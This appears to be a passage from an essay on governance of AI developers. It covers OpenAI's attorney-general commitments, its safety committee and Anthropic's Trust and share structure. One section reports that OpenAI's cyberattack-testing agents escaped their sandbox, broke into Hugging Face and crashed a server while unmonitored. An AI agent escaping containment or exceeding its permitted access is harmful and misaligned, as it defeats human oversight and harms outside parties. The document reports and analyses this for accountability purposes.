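The court that heard Musk's case never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Two attorneys general had already used their authority over charities to bargain with the company. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review in October 2024. That December, OpenAI proposed to let a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the whole business while the nonprofit worked on health care, education and science. After Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, pressed the company, it agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control of the PBC.

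California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding between the nonprofit and the California Department of Justice (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, issued a statement of no objection the next day, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarises its conditions. The two sets of commitments are nearly identical, and Not For Private Gain counts 20 of them. They settle who controls the PBC and how its directors must decide safety questions, but they do not forbid any line of business.

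### Control through one class of stock

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N. Only the holder of these shares can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation also received about a quarter of the PBC's ordinary equity, which would not by itself let it choose the board.

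If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removing a director, the holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for removal. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement.

The PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change it. The nonprofit must also warn the attorney general before it consents to certain changes:

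| What the PBC wants to do | Does it need the nonprofit's approval? | Does California's attorney general get notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Change its mission | Yes | Yes, 21 days |
| Sell itself to a new controlling owner | Yes | Yes, 21 days |
| Amend its charter to weaken the Class N shares | Yes | Yes, 21 days |
| Sell material assets but keep the same owner | Yes | No |
| Start a new line of business | No | No |

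The 21-day period gives the attorney general time to act, but no veto. It starts only when he has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. If he objects and the nonprofit goes ahead anyway, he has to persuade a court. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes under the memorandum. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and it applies only to the attorney general and the nonprofit, so employees and customers presumably can't sue to enforce it.

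The nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N shares, which would end the nonprofit's power to appoint directors and its approval rights. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control, which requires notice, but the memorandum doesn't define the term.

### Decisions that must leave out profit

A PBC's directors ordinarily balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. But the charter of OpenAI's PBC requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues". Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this rule the most important concession that the attorneys general won.

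The rule limits the reasons directors may consider but leaves the decision to them. Suppose the biology developer were a PBC with the aim of improving human health, and adopted this rule. Its directors would have to decide whether the proposed chatbot was safe without considering the $400 million a year they expected from it. Once satisfied that it was safe, they could consider the money in deciding whether to sell it. The strong clause would forbid the chatbot even if it was safe.

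A director can also raise money as a means to the mission. The OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, includes technical leadership as one of those principles. A director could argue that a six-month delay would give the lead to a less careful rival and leave less money for safety research. This argument concerns the mission, but it supports the same choice as an argument about stockholders' returns, so a judge would have trouble telling which had persuaded the director.

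The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues", but it includes everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee decides, so the committee can bring a matter under the rule by taking it up. It is harder to tell whether the rule covers other decisions.

Suppose a defence ministry offers OpenAI $500 million to use an existing model for planning operations. The directors could call this a security issue because the model's mistakes might kill people, in which case they must ignore the $500 million. They may weigh the money if they instead say that safety and security concern how a model behaves and whether someone can steal it, and that a new customer for a model that has already passed review raises no new issue.

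It is just as uncertain whether the mission-only rule covers lobbying. If legislators proposed compulsory outside audits of frontier models, OpenAI's directors might consider paying for a campaign against the bill. The audits could make models safer, but the decision to campaign wouldn't itself involve developing or releasing a model. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

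A founder copying this rule could avoid much of the doubt about what it covers by listing the decisions, such as training above a set compute threshold, weakening a safeguard or selling to a military. The founder could also let the safety committee settle unclear cases.

### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to its board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the first members (OpenAI, 2024). Its chair is now Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not be a director of the PBC, but can attend the PBC's board meetings and must receive the safety information its directors get.

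The memorandum also requires a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is stronger than a stockholder's or attorney general's under the rules on unauthorised acts, because the committee can halt a release without proving to a judge that anyone broke a rule. But the approval right depends on the same undefined phrase, and OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

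Kolter testified in Musk's case in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript.

The quoted testimony about delays is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers propose, but weaker evidence that the 2025 agreements are the reason. It doesn't give the dates, the models or the length of the delays, and the committee had existed for more than a year before the attorneys general finished their review. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respected the committee, or because the delays barely affected their plans.

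### The promise to stop competing

In the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that a race late in AGI development would leave developers no time for adequate precautions.

Both attorneys general wanted to keep the OpenAI Charter. Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called it one of their key concessions. The California memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC will use to carry out its mission. An attorney general could therefore object if OpenAI took the Charter down. It would be harder to argue that OpenAI must stop work on a particular day, because the promise to stop is not in the PBC's legal charter and the memorandum does not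 specify who decides when the condition has been met.

If Anthropic announced that it expected to build AGI within a year, OpenAI's directors could reply that they expected to build it first, that Anthropic was not close, or that Anthropic did not share their values. The memorandum provides no test for any of these answers. The timing matters because Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

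The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September, but Not For Private Gain found little sign of how OpenAI now regards it and asked how the company would keep it. In a late November essay, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The company also proposed that all developers prove that their safeguards work before passing set levels of capability, partly so that careful developers would not fall behind. OpenAI could keep competing under such shared rules, whereas the older promise might require it to stop.

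### Nine directors on both boards

When Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, the nonprofit had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. As nonprofit directors, those nine must supervise the PBC for the public's benefit and remove its directors if necessary, which would mean removing themselves or their colleagues. To address this conflict, the memorandum requires annual training on their separate duties and a second director who, like the committee's chair, serves only the nonprofit.

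The PBC's board must also have a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides who is independent. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

OpenAI had a year to find the second nonprofit-only director. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said Christiano's experience would strengthen their oversight.

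The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign website, says OpenAI did the minimum at the last minute with this appointment, though by the site's own account OpenAI was about six weeks early. Its complaint about the overall balance is stronger, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The other two, Christiano and Kolter, can raise objections but can't win a vote of the full board by themselves.

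The nonprofit also has a large financial interest in the PBC's success. A tax filing obtained by the New York Times valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If a delayed release cut the PBC's value by 10%, the nonprofit would lose about $14 billion on its equity alone. It is also due extra shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain warns could lead the safety committee to favour speed. The safety rule was meant to keep directors from weighing such gains in safety decisions, though they can argue that more money would let the nonprofit do more good.

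### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its AI agents, programs that use a model to pursue a task over many steps, escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. Not For Private Gain lists earlier warnings, drawing on OpenAI's own reports and press accounts. Agents had been exchanging messages on an internal system since May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. OpenAI was not running software on the agents that could have checked their reasoning.

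As a result, the campaign considers the mission-only rule "potentially noncompliant". The incident is strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but it doesn't establish that directors weighed profit against safety. The rule applies to the PBC's board, and employees seem to have made the decisions in June and July. If no director considered whether to continue the tests, the board made no decision that the rule could govern.

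The safety committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. Halting a release would not have prevented the escape, because the agents escaped during OpenAI's own tests, but the committee could have required working monitors on every dangerous test. It could do so only if someone told it about the danger. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did, so it is unclear whether the committee was doing its job.

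Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors. Under the memorandum, the PBC must give the nonprofit the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. The committee can therefore get investigators if the nonprofit's board, which is made up mostly of PBC directors, insists on them.

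OpenAI gives a more favourable account. It put the safety committee in charge of overseeing its investigation, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. In August it promised to revise its Preparedness Framework (its rules for judging when a model is safe to release) and slowed some training in the meantime. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These are substantial steps, but most of them came after the attack, and they don't show what the committee knew before it.

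Not For Private Gain judged that OpenAI had kept five of the 20 commitments and presumed that it had kept eight more. It rated three as potentially broken and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The campaign opposed the restructuring, so a neutral reviewer might have rated some commitments differently. Its table still shows how little an outsider can check, because even a determined critic had to presume compliance with eight commitments.

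### The first report and California's lawsuit

At least once a year, the PBC must publish a report that demonstrates progress towards its mission, which is a stricter requirement than Delaware's ordinary reporting rule for PBCs. Not For Private Gain expected the first report around the end of October 2026 and had seen none by September. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The memorandum sets no calendar date for the report and doesn't specify its contents, so OpenAI could comply by listing useful products without mentioning the safety committee.

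Bonta has taken firmer action over the July attack. In September he announced a formal investigation, and a few weeks later he served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued both the nonprofit and the PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it supervised them.

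IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two claims, one under California's law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices and one that treats unsafe testing as a public nuisance. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants orders changing OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the orders and the surrender of profits matter much more.

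OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed the suit.

Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum or of a charitable trust. Bonta chose laws that he could also use against a developer with no charitable history. That was probably easier, because he can argue from what OpenAI did and told the public, without proving what its directors intended. The memorandum also sets no penalty for breaking it. It may still have helped his office, since senior managers must meet state officials every quarter, but nobody outside those meetings knows what OpenAI disclosed there.

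### What a public offering could change

OpenAI filed paperwork for a public share offering in June 2026 and now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Selling ordinary shares would not in itself end the nonprofit's control, because its Class N shares carry the right to appoint directors, however small its percentage stake becomes. The PBC would generally need the nonprofit's approval to create other shares that vote on directors. If the offering required a charter amendment that materially weakened the Class N rights, the attorney general would get his 21 days' notice.

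The nonprofit's percentage matters when other stockholders try to remove a director. If new shares reduced its stake from 26% to 15%, removing a director over its objection would require the votes of about 78% of the remaining shares, down from 90%. The other stockholders still couldn't choose the replacement or remove more than a third of the board in a year. But a director who had delayed a profitable model would have more reason to worry about being removed by investors.

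The safety committee's approval right is in a contract, separate from the Class N shares, so keeping those shares would not automatically preserve it. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general any material amendment to that contract and warn him before materially changing the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the offering.

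## Protecting the purpose from later amendment

OpenAI's PBC cannot change its mission without written approval from the nonprofit that holds its Class N shares. Most companies have no outside party whose approval is required. If the biology developer adopts the strong clause without further protection, its board and the holders of a majority of its voting stock can delete the clause as soon as they want to train a general model.

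### The ordinary vote

Section 242 of the Delaware Code measures the stockholder vote on a charter amendment against all the outstanding voting stock, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A class of shares also gets a separate vote if the amendment would harm that class's powers or special rights. Deleting a clause that limits the company to biology wouldn't normally trigger a separate vote, because it changes the company's business but not the rights of any share.

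A PBC gives up its status in the same way. Section 363 once required approval by two-thirds of the outstanding stock, but Delaware repealed that requirement in 2020, and a majority is now enough.

A company can also give up the status without announcing it. Elon Musk's xAI began in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC. It had dropped the status by 9 May 2024, but this became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. xAI made the change under Nevada's rules, but a private company with few stockholders can often get the votes it needs in any state.

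### Making the vote harder to win

Delaware lets a charter require more than a bare majority to approve an amendment. Suppose the biology developer's charter requires 80% of the voting stock to approve any change to the strong clause. Opponents of the clause can't first repeal the 80% rule with a bare majority, because section 242 requires the same 80% vote to remove it.

The founders can block a change as long as they hold more than 20% of the votes. If they start with 40%, and each investment round gives a quarter of the enlarged company to new investors, their share falls to 30%, then 22.5%, then about 17%. After the third round, they can no longer block a change alone. Frontier AI developers raise large amounts of money often, so a supermajority rule may protect the purpose least when the company has become powerful.

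A high threshold can also prevent a company from correcting mistakes in its purpose clause. In a listed company, many small investors never vote. If holders of only 75% of the shares vote, an 80% threshold is impossible to reach even if they all agree. The biology developer then could not add the small misuse monitor that its clause accidentally forbids.

British companies have a higher default threshold, because changing the articles requires 75% of the votes cast. The *Companies Act 2006* also lets founders entrench a provision by setting stricter conditions for changing it. But the members can still change an entrenched provision if they all agree, so founders who own the whole company can't use entrenchment to bind themselves.

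A charter can create a single special share, often called a golden share, and provide that nobody may change the company's purpose without the consent of the share's holder. This veto applies whatever percentage of votes favors the change. The share needs no right to dividends. Its holder can be a mission guardian, meaning a person or body with no financial stake in the company that holds power over it in order to protect its purpose.

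The guardian might lose interest or fall under the managers' influence. Founders can reduce that danger by putting the share in a purpose trust, whose trustees hold property for a stated purpose rather than for particular people. The clothing company Patagonia did this in 2022 with all its voting stock, which was 2% of its shares. The other 98%, which carry no votes, went to an environmental nonprofit. Because the trust holds all the votes, an investor who wants to change Patagonia's purpose can't buy any on the market.

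### Foundations and locked assets

Foundations control some large European companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark holds about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk's capital but 77% of its votes, because it owns a class of shares with extra voting power. Outside investors can therefore own most of the company without the power to change its charter. Danish foundations also need permission from public authorities to change their own purposes.

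A controlling foundation can still push for commercial success. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that its chairman and other independent directors would leave after disagreeing with the foundation, which wanted to replace more of the board and do it faster as the company lost ground in the obesity drug market. The foundation's chairman then became chairman of the company's board. A foundation that depends on a company's dividends has a financial stake in it, so it isn't strictly a mission guardian. That stake gives it a reason to avoid ruinous decisions, but also to tolerate profitable departures from the company's purpose.

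An asset lock removes some of the reward for abandoning the purpose. In a British community interest company, members cannot take the company's assets for themselves. If the company closes, any assets left after it pays its debts go to a charity or another company with the same lock. If it has shares, it can generally pay no more than 35% of its distributable profits to private shareholders. It cannot convert into an ordinary company, and a public regulator must approve changes to its objects.

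The regulator asks whether a reasonable person might think the company's activities benefit the community. A free medical chatbot could easily pass that test, so the biology developer would still need its strong clause. The developer would also struggle to pay for chips, because the limit on dividends makes its shares unattractive to the investors who supply frontier developers with billions.

Germany's governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to create a new legal form with tied assets, and a group of law professors has published a draft. Under the draft, members could vote but could not take profits out of the company or sell it for their own gain, and they could not later vote to remove this asset lock. Investors could lend to the company for a return. The form is meant to keep a business independent across generations, and like the British one, it would protect the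 company's wealth more directly than its line of business.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic combines a purpose trust with a special share. It created the Class T share when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023, and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit properly when its decisions might have effects far beyond Anthropic.

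In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the Trust, write that it would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms. They can ask Anthropic for information, though it may withhold some, such as confidential details about customers.

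The trustees must try to combine profit with Anthropic's mission. Their instructions are therefore about as broad as the company's own purpose clause, and a trustee who wanted to stop a new line of business could cite no list of forbidden activities. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can replace directors, who can dismiss him.

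A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue trustees who neglect their duties, so Delaware lets the trust agreement name others who can. Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. So the people the Trust is meant to restrain can sue its trustees. That right may matter only if the trustees break the agreement's rules. Anthropic had not published the agreement by early October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) called on it to do so.

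The designers also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe. They argue that a novel arrangement needs some flexibility, and that commitment should become firmer as the technology becomes more powerful.

The size of the supermajority became public in 2024, when a blogger obtained Anthropic's charter from Delaware. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two alternative ways for stockholders to approve a change to the Trust's powers. The thresholds rose in November 2025:

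| Date | Separate majorities of three groups | Or one combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | More than half of the founders' common stock, of the Series A shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of all voting power |
| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' common stock, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares | 85% of all voting power |

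At least 75% of the board also had to agree, which on a board of five means four directors. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to support any change that weakened the Trust.

But according to the same post, these thresholds covered the provisions about the Trust's share and the amendment rule itself. The public benefit was stated in another article of the charter. So unless investors had a separate veto in some other agreement, the charter made it harder to weaken the Trust than to rewrite the company's purpose. Willison found that Anthropic had already reworded that purpose once.

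### The share classes after the public offering

Anthropic rebuilt its share structure when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The first draft of its prospectus left control with the Trust, and a later draft added a share for the founders, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The cover of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 describes five classes:

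| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors, and generally nothing else |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | General matters, with one vote per share |
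| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Classes T, F and E carry no right to the company's profits. The Trust now elects four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can direct its full 50.1% of the vote. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes.

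The founders together also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, according to figures in Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?* (2026). These shares make up roughly an eighth of the company, so the seven founders have well over 50.1% of the vote if they all agree.

### Would a change of purpose pass?

The prospectus cover doesn't give the vote required to remove the word "responsible" from Anthropic's purpose. If Delaware's ordinary rule applies, four of the seven directors must approve the change, followed by a majority of the general vote. The Trust has no general vote, and the change wouldn't affect the rights of its share, so it would probably have no say except through the directors it elects.

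| The Trust's four directors | The founders | The other stockholders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All oppose | All support | All support | Fails on the board, 4 to 3 |
| One supports | Four of seven support | All oppose | Passes, 4 to 3 and then 50.1% to 49.9% |
| All support | Four of seven oppose | All support | Fails, with 49.9% in favour |
| All support | Deadlocked | 60% support | Passes, because the founders' share follows the others |

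In each case, the three directors whom the Trust doesn't elect support the change. The other stockholders' 49.9% includes any Class A shares the founders own.

Outside investors can't change the purpose by themselves, even if they buy every share on the market. Insiders could do it much more easily. If Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three board seats that the Trust doesn't fill, six people would be enough. They are the directors in those three seats, one director elected by the Trust, and two more founders. The trustees could stop the change by replacing the Trust-elected director who supported it, but only before the board voted.

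The Trust has power only through a board majority, so a vacancy weakens it further and needs to be filled quickly. loops reports that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October, and that Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. If the Trust's three sitting directors had opposed a change and the other three had supported it, Amodei could normally have decided the matter.

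Requiring the Trust's direct consent to any change of purpose could close this gap. If Anthropic's charter contains such a rule, or requires a larger vote, the results in the table would be different. Someone judging the structure should look for that rule in the charter's amendment article, since the right to elect directors doesn't by itself give the Trust a right to consent.

### Who can overrule the Trust?

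Accounts differ on who can overrule the Trust, partly because Anthropic changed its structure during 2026. In June, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Gioino (2026) calls this power a "kill switch" in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

In October, loops read the charter that Anthropic had adopted in September and found no provision letting stockholders override the Trust. The charter allowed the Trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the Trust agreed and several classes of stockholders approved by large majorities. loops inferred that any override must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The inference is plausible because the designers had described a failsafe that spanned several documents, but outsiders could not read the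 agreement to confirm it.

Anthropic then planned another charter for the public offering. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This power could explain why Anthropic gave employees a class of shares that votes only on limited matters. The prospectus cover is consistent with that reading but doesn't confirm it, because it doesn't list those matters or mention an override.

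If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the Trust has moved away from investors. The threat to the trustees would then come less from fund managers who want higher profits and more from the people the trustees supervise, who also own a great deal of Anthropic's stock. Employees may care more about safety than ordinary investors do, but the trustees can't assume that staff will support them. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against the board that had dismissed him.

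The founders' power has no end date as long as at least three of them stay at Anthropic. If the number stays below three for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The cancellation would therefore come about a year and a half after the number drops below three.

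The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving three years. A hostile buyer normally needs two annual elections to win a majority on such a board. If someone not committed to the mission obtained the Trust's share, the public benefit provisions would remain in the charter and still bind the directors, but the new holder would choose most of the people who interpret the charter's purpose.

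### The Ben & Jerry's dispute

Anthropic's designers wanted guardians because, as Morley and colleagues wrote, the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies did not yet constrain AI developers. An internal guardian can act without waiting for legislators, and it keeps its power when the founders are under pressure to make money. Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, think such guardians are dangerous even to their own mission, which they call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

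When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the ice cream maker's social mission. Its members chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about twenty years the two sides largely kept their disagreements private.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's, then owned by Unilever, announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because its independent board wanted to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. The decision led to counterboycotts and lawsuits, and several American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments from their pension funds. Unilever's shares fell by 8% in a week and by more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion in market value.

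In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's board and gave an Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the group. It also removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, which Ben & Jerry's said was punishment for supporting its activism. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, then left the company. Gioino reports that Fried and Reiter concluded the guardians had cost investors billions and brought about the sales they wanted to prevent.

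The ice cream licence plainly hurt Unilever, but nobody can attribute the whole fall in its market value to the dispute. Unilever lowered its forecast for profit margins in the same week as the July announcement, and in January 2022 investors reacted badly to its attempt to buy a large consumer health business. The shares that the pension funds sold were worth less than a twentieth of the fall.

Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI in 2023. Its nonprofit directors dismissed Altman, but reinstated him after nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Most of the directors who had opposed him left. Fried argues that these directors, too, achieved the opposite of what they intended, because OpenAI ended up with fewer people who put safety first.

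Fried and Reiter count only three for-profit businesses that have ever given guardians power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two troubled cases out of three would be a worrying record, but the sample is very small and the record omits quieter successes. For example, OpenAI's safety committee has formally requested delays to two models without any public revolt.

Both failures could equally suggest that the guardians had too little power. Ben & Jerry's board could object to a sale but didn't control the assets, so Unilever could give the licence away. OpenAI's board had the legal right to choose a chief executive but couldn't make employees work for the person it chose. Greater legal powers might have solved the first problem but would not have solved the second, because no charter can stop staff from resigning.

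Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because trustees who know that investors can remove them will compromise earlier. The same threat makes them less able to protect the company's purpose, since investors are most likely to act on it when safety is expensive. His preference also depends on investors having the power to remove the Trust, which they may no longer have. Even if the arrangement works, he expects that needing the Trust's agreement will throw "sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

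### A guardian for one clause

Much of this criticism concerns guardians with wide discretion. Ben & Jerry's board took a position on an international conflict, and OpenAI's board tried to replace the chief executive. The biology developer can give its guardian a much smaller job, because the strong clause already specifies what the company may not do. The founders could create one share, give it to a medical research charity and add a seventh rule:

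> (7) The company shall not change, remove or avoid rules 1 to 7, whether by amendment, merger, conversion or otherwise, without the written consent of the holder of the guardian share. The share carries no dividends and no other vote. Its holder may not sell it or accept anything of value for giving or refusing consent.

The rule includes the words "merger, conversion or otherwise" because Delaware courts tend to read special voting rights narrowly. If it mentioned only amendments, the board might merge the company into a new one whose charter lacks these limits, and argue that it had not amended the charter. The ban on payment prevents the company from buying the charity's consent with a large donation.

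Even if 95% of the biology developer's stockholders vote to allow a general model, the charity can block the change, however much the founders' stake has shrunk. If the company instead wants to train the small misuse monitor, the charity can consent and an ordinary majority of stockholders can amend the purpose to allow it. An 80% rule might have made that amendment impossible. Investors also know in advance what the charity can block, and that it has no vote on the chief executive, the price of the models or a political boycott.

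The charity could still refuse a sensible amendment because it doesn't understand the technology or fears criticism. The founders can require it to consult the independent reviewer and give written reasons within 60 days. They also need to name a second charity to receive the share if the first one closes, or the company might have no one to ask for approval.

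## Single-purpose companies and contractual restrictions

The charity that holds the biology developer's guardian share can block an amendment, but it has no money at stake and may not notice if the company breaks the strong clause. Lenders often use a borrower's charter and contracts to confine it to one asset or activity. Such a company is called a single-purpose entity, and its lenders have a reason to watch it because their money is at stake.

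### A company that may do only one thing

Suppose a property group wants to borrow against a shopping centre. It moves the centre into a new company that owns nothing else, and a lender makes that company a single loan. If the group's other businesses fail, their creditors should have no claim on the centre. According to the law firm Vorys, such a company typically needs the lender's consent to borrow more, sell its one asset, merge or amend its founding documents.

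Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and they publish the features they look for in single-purpose companies. S&P Global Ratings' *Structured Finance* (2017), which covers deals outside the United States, lists seven. American single-purpose entities have much the same features.

| Feature | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A purpose limited to the deal | Claims against the company from unrelated business |
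| Limits on further debt | New creditors who could force it into insolvency |
| An independent director with a veto over insolvency proceedings | A parent that starts proceedings for its own convenience |
| Limits on mergers and reorganisations | Loss of the other protections in a merger with an ordinary company |
| Limits on amending the founding documents | Removal of the restrictions before the company repays the debt |
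| Separateness from the parent | A court that uses the company's assets to pay the parent's creditors |
| A security interest, which is a right to take assets if the debt goes unpaid | Other creditors who start proceedings to reach those assets |

The company stays separate by keeping covenants, or contractual promises, to maintain its own books and bank accounts, trade in its own name, use its own invoices and stationery, and correct anyone who mistakes it for its parent. These promises matter because in some countries a court can pool the assets of two companies whose affairs are too mixed to separate.

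Founders can put the purpose limit in the charter, the loan agreement or both. A sample covenant in *Special Purpose Acquisition Rights*, from Law Insider's library of contract clauses, requires the borrower to remain a special-purpose (single-purpose) entity "until the Debt has been paid in full". The biology developer could repeat its strong clause in a loan agreement. Training a general model would then be a default, a breach that lets the lender use the remedies in the contract without owning stock or relying on section 124.

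### Why the limits usually hold

A lender can act quickly when a borrower defaults. *In re General Growth Properties, Inc* (Gropper, 2009), a bankruptcy judge's opinion, describes a shopping mall owner in Tucson that failed to repay a $118 million loan by an agreed date. The interest rate rose from 5% to 9.26%, adding about $5 million a year, and the owner had to put all its spare cash towards the debt. Another lender in the same case, Citibank, began foreclosure, the process of taking the property. These lenders were responding to unpaid debts, but a contract can attach similar consequences to entering a forbidden line of business.

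The lender also gains nothing by relaxing the limit. If the company that owns the shopping centre opens a casino, the lender still gets only its interest however well the casino does, and it may lose its money if the casino fails. A stockholder would share in the profits and might well vote for the casino.

The parent also has little reason to fight the limit, because it can open the casino through another subsidiary. The biology developer's founders, however, want to confine the whole business, so people who want to build a chatbot can't do it elsewhere in the group and have more reason to fight the limit. The record of single-purpose entities is therefore less encouraging for AI than it first appears.

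### General Growth Properties

General Growth Properties owned or managed more than 200 American shopping centres through a group of about 750 companies. Its mortgages typically lasted three to seven years and ended with a large final payment, which it expected to cover with a new loan. When the credit markets collapsed in 2008, it could not get new loans, although its shopping centres were still earning good money.

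In April 2009 the parent and its subsidiaries put 388 companies into Chapter 11, the American bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. Many of the subsidiaries were solvent single-purpose entities. The law firm Proskauer notes that lenders had designed loans to entities like these partly to keep borrowers from using bankruptcy to delay foreclosure.

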